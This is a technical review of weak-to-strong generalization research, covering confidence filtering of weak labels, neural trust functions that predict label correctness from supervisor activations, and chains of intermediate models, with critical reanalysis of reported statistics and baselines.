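People who train medical image classifiers often have few expert labels but many images that a general model can label cheaply. Xu and colleagues studied this situation in May 2026. In their main test, BiomedCLIP, a 400-million-parameter model pretrained on biomedical images and captions, judged whether small images of lymph-node tissue contained cancer. The students were smaller image networks, with 8 to 89 million parameters, so "weak" here describes the quality of the labels. The students also had little medical knowledge from pretraining.

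BiomedCLIP labeled 72.8% of images correctly. The filter kept only images that the model gave a cancer probability of at least 0.70 or at most 0.03. About 51% of the images remained, and accuracy on those was 83.6%. Per 10,000 images, the filter removed about 1,900 wrong labels and 3,000 correct ones, so it discarded far fewer labels than keeping only the top fifth would.

The table shows the AUC of the smallest student with different numbers of expert labels. The last column gives the change in AUC from filtering the weak labels.

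| Expert labels | Expert labels only | With 50,000 weak labels | Change from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 | −0.005 to −0.007 |
| 20 | 0.662 | 0.851 | −0.005 to −0.007 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| 500 | 0.922 | 0.844 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 | +0.01 to +0.03 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to a change in what limits the student. With 20 or fewer expert labels, the student needs more data of almost any quality, so discarding half the weak labels hurts slightly. With 50 or more, the labeller's systematic errors are the larger problem, so a smaller but more accurate set of labels helps.

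With 500 or more expert labels, dropping the weak labels works best. Even the largest gain from filtering would raise the AUC at 500 to only about 0.87, well below the 0.922 from expert labels alone. The filter is therefore most useful with around 50 to 100 expert labels, where weak labels are close to doing more harm than good.

On other data, this crossover came between 20 and 50 expert labels for photographs of skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays. Xu and colleagues propose a test to run before adding any weak labels. They train one student on the expert labels, estimate the best score the weak labels can support, and compare the two on held-out expert labels. They add the weak labels only if the estimated score for the weak labels is higher. On the skin and chest images, the test correctly predicted whether weak labels would help in 39 of 42 settings, including all 30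 where the effect was statistically clear.

The same study also compared BiomedCLIP's errors with random errors at the same rate. On the tissue images, students trained with random errors reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, while those trained on BiomedCLIP's labels stayed near 0.85. Since 27% of the labels were wrong in both cases, label purity alone could not have predicted the difference. On chest X-rays, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels did better, by about 0.03 to 0.04. Most of the chest conditions are rare, so random flips create far more false positives than there are true cases. BiomedCLIP can at least roughly tell normal from abnormal, so it tends to be right about which patients are ill.

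Two alternatives to a fixed cut-off gave mixed results on the skin images. Weighting each label by the labeller's confidence changed the AUC by between −0.03 and +0.04, depending on the number of expert labels. In co-teaching, two networks select training examples for each other based on how well the examples fit. This helped more, raising the AUC from 0.624 to 0.755 with 1,000 expert labels, but using expert labels alone gave 0.854.

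### When filtering pays

OpenAI's result appears to conflict with the mathematics results. Burns and colleagues found no benefit from filtering once labels were 70% to 80% correct, but Shi and colleagues gained 5 points on GSM8K with a supervisor that was 75% accurate. The strictness of the filter probably explains part of this difference. By the break-even rule, keeping only the top fifth of labels at that accuracy can't help. The medical filter, which kept half, is about 10% above break-even by the same rule, and its measured effects were also small, some positive and some negative.

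The form of the labels probably also matters. A doubtful yes/no label can be soft, so it has little effect on an undecided student. A wrong mathematics solution trains the student on every line of mistaken working at full weight, so removing it helps more. Self-consistency over ten attempts may also detect errors better than a single probability, and the voting it involves improves the labels even without a filter.

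The findings on supervisor accuracy are harder to reconcile. OpenAI's filter helped most with the worst labels, but the weakest supervisor in the mathematics experiments, DeepSeek on MATH, needed the loosest filter. These accuracies aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% on a yes/no question and almost nothing on a mathematics problem. Still, the DeepSeek result shows that bad labels don't always call for strict filtering. If a supervisor's repeated answers to hard problems rarely match, a high threshold may leave few examples, most of them easy.

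The evidence on hard questions is mixed too. OpenAI's controlled experiments show that discarding them can hurt performance even when the labels are perfect. But in the mathematics experiments, returning the discarded problems helped Llama least reliably on MATH, where the loss of hard problems was well documented. The student's new answers to those problems may have contained too many errors.

Filtering looks most promising when the supervisor's confidence is lower on the labels it gets wrong, its errors are too systematic for more data to cancel out, and many varied questions remain after filtering. If most errors are random or the student has very little data, it is better to keep the low-confidence labels.

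A developer needs some ground truth to tell these situations apart. Shi and colleagues used test answers to compare thresholds, the selective method was trained on correct answers to another dataset, and the medical study used expert labels. With a small set of trusted labels, a developer could also train a model to predict which weak labels are correct, as neural trust functions do, instead of relying on the supervisor's confidence.

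## Can a trained predictor of label correctness filter better than confidence?

A supervisor can be confident and wrong, so a confidence filter keeps some wrong labels. The supervisor's activations contain more information than its confidence, and some of it may indicate whether an answer is right. In *Trust Functions*, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Arda Uzunoğlu, Alvin Zhang and Daniel Khashabi train a small network to predict from those activations whether a weak label is correct. The network, which they call a neural trust function, gives each label a trust score between 0 and 1. They then train the student on the labels with the highest scores.

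### How a trust function works

The method needs a source dataset with known answers and a target dataset without them. The supervisor first answers the source questions. At the last token of each answer, the supervisor's final layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers (1,024 in the smallest Qwen3 model) that reflects both the question and the answer. The trust function learns to predict from this list whether the answer was correct. The supervisor then answers the target questions, and the trust function scores those answers. The trust function adds little computation because the supervisor already produces the hidden states when it answers.

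Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested several inputs for the trust function on chess puzzles. With the hidden state from the last token of the answer, the trust function had an AUC of 0.96 for ranking correct labels above wrong ones. The last token of the question, before the supervisor had written its move, gave only 0.74, and averaging over all the answer's tokens gave 0.77. The AUC also rose with the amount of source data, from 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

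### Results on multiple-choice knowledge

For the knowledge tests, the source was MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The targets were five other multiple-choice benchmarks: OpenBookQA, the easy and hard parts of ARC, SciQ, and SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model supervised OLMo2 students, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supervised Qwen3 students.

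On each benchmark, Uzunoğlu and colleagues had every filter keep as many labels as the supervisor got right, up to 2,000. They used ground truth only to count the correct labels, but a developer without ground truth couldn't make this count. Their "naive" baseline is a random selection of the same size, so the comparison doesn't show how the student would do if trained on all the weak labels.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five benchmarks, for four of the eight students.

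| Training labels | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor itself | 43.1 | 43.1 | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| Student before training | 65.1 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 79.4 |
| Random selection | 69.3 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 86.0 |
| Confidence | 69.2 | 75.1 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| Confidence, with examples | 72.0 | 77.9 | 79.4 | 86.5 |
| Agreement | 70.9 | 76.7 | 77.2 | 85.1 |
| Reward model | 68.8 | 78.4 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
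| Trust function | 73.7 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 |
| Ground truth | 73.8 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 87.0 |

"Confidence, with examples" puts five solved questions in the supervisor's prompt before measuring its confidence. "Agreement" keeps questions on which two different supervisors give the same answer. "Reward model" uses the best of three public answer-scoring models for each benchmark.

The trust function was the best filter for seven of the eight students and was 0.2 points behind the best filter for the eighth. Ordinary confidence was barely better than random selection, but adding the five examples brought it closer to the trust function.

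*Trust Functions* describes a result as "near-lossless" when a significance test finds no difference from training on ground truth. Five of the eight students met this standard. One did significantly better than with ground truth, and two did significantly worse. But each test is one-sided, in whichever direction the result fell, which doubles the rate of false positives. The eight differences are all smaller than one percentage point, and none would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

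### Recovery compared with PGR

The paper's summary statistic looks like PGR but has a different baseline:

recovery = (student − untrained student) / (ceiling − untrained student).

PGR has the supervisor's score in both places where recovery has the untrained student's. The difference is large for OLMo2-13B on the knowledge tests. With random selection, its recovery is

(74.7 − 73.8) / (81.2 − 73.8) = 12%,

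but its PGR is

(74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 83%.

This student already had a PGR of 81% before any training because it was far better at the questions than its supervisor. Random weak labels added less than a point of accuracy, which is apparent from recovery but not from PGR. With the trust function, the student scores 96% on recovery and 99% on PGR, so the choice of measure barely changes that score but greatly changes its lead over the baseline.

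### Did the source contain the target questions?

On the knowledge benchmarks, the trust function's AUC was almost perfect for OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC (0.996 to 1.000 for both supervisors), but only 0.69 to 0.85 for SciQ and SocialIQA. Surprisingly, trust functions trained on MMLU had a higher average AUC (0.92) than those trained on the target benchmarks' own questions (0.82). Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the amount of training data, since MMLU provided about 100,000 labelled examples and most of the other training sets have 1,000 to 10,000.

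Overlap between the training and target questions could also explain this result. MMLU has about 16,000 exam questions of its own, and the roughly 100,000 training questions distributed with it come from other datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the trust function was trained on those questions, its training data probably included many of the target questions, along with whether the supervisor got them right. It could then have memorised which of the supervisor's answers were correct. The paper reports no check for such overlap.

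The students' scores fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. On the three benchmarks with near-perfect AUC, the trust function beat random selection by an average of 3.2 points and confidence with examples by 1.3. On SciQ and SocialIQA, it beat random selection by an average of 1.3 points and confidence with examples by 0.2. OpenBookQA accounts for about four fifths of OLMo2-13B's average gain over random selection. On that benchmark, training on randomly selected weak labels reduced the student's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%, while training on labels selected by the trust function raised it to 78.8%.

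The knowledge results are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear. The tests in mathematics and chess don't depend on MMLU.

### Results on mathematics

For mathematics, the trust function was trained on MATH and then scored the supervisor's answers to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The students trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards attempts whose final answer matches the label, and were tested on AIME, an American school competition. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Stated confidence" is how sure the supervisor said it was when asked.

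| Training labels | 1.7B to 4B | 1.7B to 8B | 4B to 8B | 8B to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor itself | 4.3 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 18.9 |
| Student before training | 10.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Random selection | 19.6 | 26.0 | 27.2 | 26.8 |
| Confidence | 20.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 27.3 |
| Stated confidence | 18.7 | 25.9 | 27.1 | 26.5 |
| Trust function | 22.0 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| Ground truth (ceiling) | 22.9 | 27.4 | 28.7 | 28.4 |

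The trust function was the best of these filters each time, but three of its four gains over random selection were below one point. About 30% of the labels it kept were wrong. A 72-billion-parameter reward model specialised in mathematics beat the trust function in one of two comparisons (23.3% against 22.0%) and did slightly worse in the other. A model that large is hardly a weak supervisor, but anyone filtering mathematics labels can use it.

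These students all belong to the Qwen family, which can improve under this kind of training even when the rewards have little to do with correctness. To check whether this explained the gains, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They trained the trust function on GSM8K and used it to select 500 MATH problems. The student scored 45.8% before training. Its score fell to 43.0% with random selection, 41.3% with confidence and 44.2% with stated confidence. It rose to 51.1% with the trust function, close to the 51.7% from ground truth. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because the other filters lowered the score and GSM8K is clearly easier than MATH.

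The paper reports a recovery of 92.2% in this test, but its formula gives 89.3%. The formula gives 92.2% with the supervisor's score as the baseline, so the reported figure is a PGR.

### Results on chess

The chess test used a single dataset of Lichess puzzles. The trust function was trained on one labelled set of puzzles and then scored the supervisor's moves on others. Pretrained models often failed to write a valid move, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues first finetuned each supervisor briefly on 10,000 labelled puzzles. Every student then trained on 50,000 selected puzzles.

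| Training labels | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor itself | 28.5 | 28.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Random selection | 37.0 | 38.3 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Confidence | 39.9 | 40.7 | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| Stated confidence | 37.7 | 38.7 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Trust function | 41.2 | 41.5 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Ground truth | 52.9 | 54.5 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

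The two larger OLMo2 students scored 12 to 13 points below ground-truth training and about one point above the confidence filter. The paper reports recoveries of 78% and 76%, but every untrained model scores zero on chess, so recovery is the student's score divided by the score from ground-truth training. By that measure, a student that matched its supervisor would have a recovery above 50%. With the supervisor's score as the baseline, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 52% for the 7B student and 50% for the 13B student.

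Wrong labels can't easily explain the shortfall. In the paper's evaluation, 93% of the labels retained from the OLMo2 supervisor were correct, compared with 95% of those from the Qwen supervisor. The filter may instead have left out puzzles that the student needed.

The Qwen results look much better. Four of the five Qwen students scored higher with trusted labels than with ground truth, Qwen3-14B by more than four points. But the ground-truth scores are a poor estimate of the best these students could do. Qwen3-14B reached only 39.9% with correct labels, while the slightly smaller OLMo2-13B reached 54.5%. In another test, doubling the correctly labelled puzzles from 25,000 to 50,000 lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 38.7% to 36.3%, which should not happen if the training works well.

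The Qwen supervisor's 6.9% accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the trust function's Brier score, the mean squared difference between its predictions and the outcomes, which was 0.113 on held-out puzzles. If 6.9% of the supervisor's moves on those puzzles had been correct, predicting 6.9% every time would have given a better score of 0.064. The supervisor was probably right much more often on those puzzles than in the final test, so a PGR based on 6.9% would be unreliable.

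### Why trusted labels might match ground truth

*Trust Functions* offers three explanations and examines them with Qwen students on chess. The table combines two of its ablations. "Official" moves are those the puzzle database lists as correct.

| Puzzles and moves used for training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, supervisor's moves | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
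| Random puzzles of matched difficulty, supervisor's moves | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Trusted puzzles, supervisor's moves | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Trusted puzzles, official moves | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random puzzles, official moves | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

The trust function's gain over random selection may come from selecting easier puzzles, since it favours puzzles with lower ratings. To test this, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random puzzles with the same spread of ratings as the trust function's selection, without selecting for correct labels. These puzzles produced about four fifths of the gain for the 1.7B student and a third for the 4B student, while the two larger students did worse than with ordinary random puzzles. Easier puzzles can therefore explain most of the gain only for the 1.7B student.

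Another explanation is that some of the labels are better than the official answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate trusted moves that the database counts as wrong. Stockfish often rated the supervisor's move higher, and 66.1% of the retained moves led to a winning checkmate. Part of this may be an artefact of how Lichess lists its answers. A post in the forum thread *Blind mode tutorial* quotes the site's documentation that a mate-in-one puzzle can have several winning moves, and another user complains that the data file lists only one. In those cases the supervisor's move is only as good as the official one.

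In the relabelling test, replacing the supervisor's moves with the official ones changed fewer than 5% of the labels and lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The 14B student lost half a point of its 4.2-point lead over training on ground truth. The other 3.7 points came from training on different puzzles. A useful further test would be to label random puzzles of matched difficulty with the official moves, to see whether easy puzzles help a large student when the labels are correct.

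The last explanation is that trusted examples produce more consistent gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the student during training. With trusted puzzles, more of the total push falls along a few shared directions. The evidence is only correlational, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't vary gradient consistency and measure the effect on accuracy. Easier and less varied puzzles could also make gradients more consistent without teaching the student more. Systematic errors push a student in a consistent direction too, so consistent gradients don't guarantee good labels.

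### Choosing a threshold with a few trusted labels

The main experiments either used ground truth to decide how many labels to keep or fixed the number. For developers who can't use ground truth this way, Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose choosing a minimum trust score that keeps as many labels as possible while limiting the share that are wrong. They choose it with a small calibration set, a sample of target questions with known answers.

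Suppose a threshold keeps n of the calibration labels and a fraction r of those are wrong. The true error rate among all labels above the threshold could be higher, because the sample might be lucky. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, limits this risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is no higher than

U = r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

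The rule picks the lowest threshold for which U is within the chosen limit.

For example, suppose 2% of the selected calibration labels are wrong, the limit is 10%, and the developer wants 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. The square root can then be at most 0.08. This requires

n ≥ ln(20) / (2 × 0.08²) ≈ 234.04,

or about 235 selected labels. If 5% of them were wrong instead, the developer would need about 600. These numbers count only the labels above the threshold. If the threshold keeps 16% of the data, getting 235 selected labels takes a calibration set of almost 1,500.

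In the chess test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used 3,000 calibration puzzles to choose a trust-score cutoff that would limit the error rate to 10% with 90% confidence. The resulting cutoff of 0.895 kept 16.1% of the remaining puzzles, and the error rate among those kept was below 10%.

The formula holds for a threshold fixed in advance, but the rule tries many thresholds and picks one that passes. With enough attempts, some threshold may pass by luck. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds tried. In the example above, trying 100 thresholds would raise the requirement from 235 selected labels to about 594. The chess test had 3,000 candidates, and with the correction no threshold met the 10% limit, since the lowest value of U was about 15%. The published result therefore uses the uncorrected formula. It worked on the held-out puzzles, but it lacks the guarantee the formula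 seems to offer.

*Trust Functions* suggests trying fewer thresholds, or choosing the threshold on one half of the calibration set and checking it on the other. The second option avoids the correction because only one threshold is tested on the other half. With both options, the guarantee covers only how many labels are wrong, not whether the errors follow a pattern. The trust function mistook the remaining wrong labels for correct ones, so they may well have something in common that the student can learn.

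### The need for correct labels

The main objection to trust functions is that they need correct labels, which are missing in the problem they are meant to solve. Uzunoğlu and colleagues reply that well-studied tasks have plenty of correct labels, so a trust function can learn from those and then score labels on a related task that has few. Their mathematics tests support this. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.84 when a trust function trained on MATH was applied to olympiad problems, or one trained on GSM8K was applied to MATH. Even a supervisor that solved fewer than 5% of AIME problems could provide useful labels.

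The reply is convincing for tasks such as mathematics, where people can grade easy problems and want help with hard ones. It is less convincing for the tasks that worried Burns and colleagues, where human judgement may be the weak label. A supervisor may make mistakes on those tasks that never occur on easier ones, so the trust function can't learn to recognise them from the source data. All the tests in the paper also have definite correct answers, and none uses human preferences between chat replies.

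The source must also have the same format as the target. A trust function trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice knowledge questions had an AUC of 0.56, little better than guessing. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried training one on about a million next-token predictions, hoping it would learn to judge correctness in general, but it didn't work reliably even on the data it was trained for. The signal the trust function uses in the hidden state seems to depend on the kind of answer the supervisor is giving.

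The experiments also lack an important baseline, a student trained directly on the labelled source data. A developer with 100,000 labelled multiple-choice questions might train on those and never use the weak labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* showed in an ablation that such training can account for much of a method's gain. The omission matters more in chess, where a trust function trained on 50,000 labelled puzzles matched the main experiment's AUC of 0.91. The ground-truth student received the same number of correct labels.

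Trust functions could still reduce the number of correct labels required when the student needs far more examples than the filter does. Qwen3-4B reached only 4.0% on chess after training on 5,000 correctly labelled puzzles, whereas a trust function trained on 1,000 had an AUC of 0.84. If a filter trained on so few labels could select 50,000 good weak labels, it would be more useful than the labels used to train it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report no student trained with such a filter.

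## Does passing labels through intermediate models reduce error?

Bootstrapping narrows the capability gap between supervisor and student without changing the original weak labels or the loss. A small model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which then labels data for a larger one still, up to the strongest model. Before the weak-to-strong experiments, alignment researchers had proposed that people could align an AI system only slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help align a more capable one, and continue from there. Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping with language models of increasing size.

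### The arithmetic of a chain

In the 2023 version, only the first model trains on ground truth. It labels a set of new questions to train the second model, which labels another new set to train the third, and so on. Each set needs to be new because a model that labelled its own training questions would tend to repeat the labels it had learned, including the wrong ones.

Suppose the first supervisor is 60% accurate, and the three larger models have ceilings of 70%, 80% and 90%. If PGR is 0.5 at every step, the students' accuracies are

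60 + 0.5 × (70 − 60) = 65%,

65 + 0.5 × (80 − 65) = 72.5%,

72.5 + 0.5 × (90 − 72.5) = 81.25%.

To match this when trained directly on the first supervisor's labels, the largest model would need a PGR of (81.25 − 60)/(90 − 60), or about 0.71. With a PGR of 0.5 it would reach only 75%, and with 0.2, 66%. The chain is most useful when PGR falls as the gap between supervisor and student grows, because it replaces one large step with several small ones that each recover a larger share of their gap.

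In this example, the chain does better even if PGR is the same at every gap. That depends on the generous assumption that each student closes half the distance to its own ceiling, wherever its supervisor's errors came from. Early failures then matter little. If the first step achieved nothing, the students would reach 60%, 70% and 80%, so a loss of 5 points at the start would lower the final result by only 1.25 points. A failure at the last step would lower it by 8.75 points.

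### Inherited errors

Most weak-to-strong experiments measure PGR with supervisors that trained on correct labels. An intermediate model in a chain makes its own mistakes and repeats some of its supervisor's. A larger pretrained model has already learned these repeated mistakes, so they probably follow patterns that such models learn easily, and the next student may well learn them too. If so, PGR would fall along the chain even if every step were the same size.

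The table repeats the example with different PGRs. The last column gives the PGR a direct step would need to match the end of the chain.

| PGR at each step | First student | Second student | Third student | Direct PGR needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 65% | 72.5% | 81.3% | 0.71 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 65% | 71% | 76.7% | 0.56 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 65% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 0.39 |
| 0.5, 0, 0 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.17 |

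In the third row, a direct step with a PGR of 0.5 would beat the chain by more than 3 points. When inherited errors are this persistent, the chain beats a direct step only if PGR falls as the gap grows, in this case from 0.5 for a small step to below 0.39 for the large one.

Existing theory doesn't settle which row is realistic. In the earlier example of Yao and colleagues' bound, a student's error could be up to 0.2 higher or lower than its supervisor's. Over three such steps, the final student's error could be up to 0.6 higher or lower than the original supervisor's, so the bound allows for errors accumulating as well as for students correcting them.

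### OpenAI's chess chain

Burns and colleagues focused on chess because PGR there was high for small gaps between supervisor and student and low for large ones. They used two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, for three rounds of weak-to-strong training. The first supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers. Each later model trained on a different set of 50,000 puzzles, labelled by the model before it.

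The chain improved PGR, most of all for the largest students. As the size gap between student and supervisor grew, accuracy kept rising with the chain but levelled off under direct training. Each student trained on the same number of puzzles, but the chain used three sets of weakly labelled puzzles in total, while direct training used one. Training a direct student on all three sets would have been a useful control, although the student might only have learned the weak supervisor's mistakes more thoroughly.

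In preliminary experiments, chains of intermediate models gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues found this unsurprising because PGR on those tasks rose or stayed roughly constant as the gap between supervisor and student grew. This explanation makes sense for the language tasks, where training a much larger student directly on the weak labels already recovers a larger share of the performance gap.

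Reward modelling is harder to explain this way. If PGR is 0.1 at every gap, the three-step example ends at 65.6% and a direct step at 63%, so the chain should still have a small advantage. Perhaps the advantage was too small to show up in preliminary experiments, since the gaps between reward models may have been narrower than the example's 30 points. Alternatively, inherited errors may have cancelled it. This second explanation is plausible because reward-model students often copied their supervisors' mistakes within a single pass through the data, but Burns and colleagues did not test it.

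The chess results should also be compared with the same model before any finetuning. OpenAI's models were pretrained on many chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher, so the larger ones could already solve some puzzles. This is why finetuning on labels from very weak supervisors could make some students worse.

PGR can be positive in such a case. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the ceiling model 60%, and the untrained student 35%. If training directly on the supervisor's labels brings the student to 30%, its PGR is 0.25, even though it got 5 points worse. If training through a chain brings it to 40%, its PGR is 0.5, and it gained 5 points over the untrained student. Part of a chain's benefit on chess may therefore come from avoiding the damage that a very weak supervisor would do.

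### A chain with trusted labels

If inherited errors limit a chain, removing wrong labels at every step should help. *Trust Functions* tested this in 2026, again on chess, with Qwen3 models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, supervised the first student, and each student then supervised the next, up to 14 billion parameters. At each step, a trust function, the predictor of label correctness described earlier, selected which labels to keep. The 4B student's score differs between the direct and chained versions, so an intermediate model must have come before it in the chain, presumably the 1.7B one.

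The table gives the percentage of test puzzles each student solved. Unless otherwise noted in the row, "direct" means the 0.6B model supplied the labels.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, direct | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random selection, chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Trust function, direct | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Trust function, direct from 8B | – | – | 46.1 |
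| Trust function, chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |

The 14B student scored 10.1 points higher when trained through the chain of intermediate models with filtered labels than when trained directly on randomly selected labels. Filtering alone added 6.0 points. Chaining added 1.0 point with random labels and 4.1 points with filtered labels.

The one-point gain from the unfiltered chain is weak evidence that chaining alone helps. Scores in this setup can move by more than one point for reasons unrelated to label quality, as the 4B student's drop after extra ground-truth training showed. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also reported each model's best result from three decoding settings, which adds a little more noise to close comparisons.

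OpenAI's unfiltered chain helped much more clearly on the same kind of task, probably because direct training left less room for improvement here. With random selection and direct training, the 4B student reached 74% of its score from ground-truth training, the 8B student 91% and the 14B student 95%. OpenAI's chain had an advantage because direct training got worse as the gap between supervisor and student grew, which did not happen here. The gap was also modest, since the largest Qwen3 model has only about 23 times as many parameters as the smallest.

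So smaller gaps alone don't explain the filtered chain's 4.1-point gain. The filter may stop errors from passing down the chain. Another possible explanation is that a better supervisor gives the filter more usable labels. The 0.6B model's trusted labels came mostly from easier puzzles. A stronger supervisor answers more hard puzzles correctly, so the filter can keep more of them without letting in many wrong labels.

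The paper's mathematics data somewhat support the second explanation. Of the answers that the trust function kept from a 1.7B supervisor, 12% were to problems rated 4 or higher for difficulty, compared with 29% for a 4B supervisor and 20% for an 8B one. One could tell the explanations apart on chess by training the 14B student on the 8B model's trusted labels, using only puzzles for which the filter had also kept the 0.6B model's labels.

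In the row for direct training from the 8B model, the 14B student scored 2.0 points higher than it did with the 0.6B supervisor. The full chain added another 2.1 points. About half of the chain's advantage over direct training from the 0.6B model could therefore be gained without a chain, if an 8B model could be prepared to label puzzles.

### The correct labels behind each step

OpenAI's chain needed correct labels only for its first supervisor. The filtered chain used 10,000 labelled puzzles to prepare its first supervisor, and also used labelled puzzles to train its trust functions. Each new supervisor needs its own trust function, because a trust function takes one supervisor's activations as input. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose chess for the chain partly because Lichess has enough puzzles to train trust functions and students over several rounds.

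The paper does not specify how many correct labels each step of the chain used, or whether the students in the chain also received the 10,000-puzzle preparation before becoming supervisors. They may not have needed it, since their training would already have taught them to write moves in the right format.

Each step needs a new trust function, but not necessarily new correct labels. The same labelled puzzles could be used for every supervisor, as long as no supervisor had trained on them, because each would answer them afresh. But a developer would still need correct labels for the target task or one much like it, and the filtered chain would use them at every step, unlike a chain that uses ground truth once and then runs on weak labels alone. The 14B student's 48.2% is also well above the roughly 40% it reached with 50,000 correct labels, but this gap may overstate how well the chain works.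 As the earlier comparison with OLMo2 suggested, the ground-truth score is probably far below what the student could do.

### When the intermediate model passes on worse answers

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) tested a chain of models on free-text answers. Unlike chess, where one move counts as correct, free-text answers let a supervisor teach the intended behaviour and bad content at the same time. The student had to learn to answer questions like a pirate. Four small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, were told to use this style and wrote the training answers. They usually managed the style but often got the facts wrong. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

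In the chain, each small model supervised GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then supervised GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o scored the final answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style, on 100 questions each from TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval. The table shows the published scores averaged over the four small models.

| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
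| Chain through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Weak and strong answers together | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Label refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

Models trained through the chain learned the style well but became much less accurate. Somerstep and colleagues concluded that the chain passed on fewer of the weak model's faults than direct finetuning did, but still too many. Accuracy fell most when Falcon was the first supervisor, with the TruthfulQA content score dropping to 2.9.

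The middle row shows results for a substitute for the auxiliary confidence loss. OpenAI's interface did not allow a custom loss, so the strong model, GPT-4o mini, was trained on two answers to each question, one from the weak model and one of its own. This preserved accuracy, but the strong model learned much less of the style. The substitute is too rough to show how the real loss would perform.

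An intermediate model can lose abilities when it is finetuned on its supervisor's labels. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a list. After finetuning on Falcon's answers, it replied in pirate style that it would instruct the user to find rhymes, and gave none. A model in that state is a poor supervisor for the next one, even though it is much more capable than Falcon. The arithmetic of the chain assumes that each student ends up between its supervisor and its ceiling, but this doesn't guarantee that the student ends up above its own starting point.

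For this reason, Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same strong model without weak supervision. This is a stricter test than a positive PGR. It suits their tasks because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini had already been trained as assistants and could answer most of the questions. It's less informative for a pretrained model that can't yet produce answers in the required format, like the Qwen3 models that scored zero on chess before training.

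### Having the strong model rewrite the labels

The last row of the table is Somerstep and colleagues' own method, label refinement. It uses the strong model to improve the weak labels before any finetuning damages it:

1. Take a few weakly labelled questions, five in the pirate experiment, and put them in the strong model's prompt as examples.
2. Add another question from the training set and have the unmodified strong model answer it.
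3. Repeat this for the remaining questions.
4. Finetune the strong model on its own new answers, without the examples in the prompt.

The examples show the strong model which style to use, but the facts come from its own knowledge. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly named Paul Newman with pirate-style examples in its prompt. On TruthfulQA, refinement matched the chain's average style score and achieved nearly twice the chain's content score. On AlpacaEval, refinement kept the content but taught less of the style than the chain did. The style transferred better when the strong model first described it in one sentence and then answered with that description in its prompt.

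Somerstep and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which a language model is a mixture of ways of answering, called concepts. Alignment means giving more weight to the right concept. Naive finetuning pulls the strong model from its default behaviour towards the weak labels, and both are some distance from the target. If their squared errors are S for the strong model's default and W for the weak supervisor, and η is the strength of the pull back towards the default, the finetuned model's expected error is at least

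(W + η²S) / (1 + η)².

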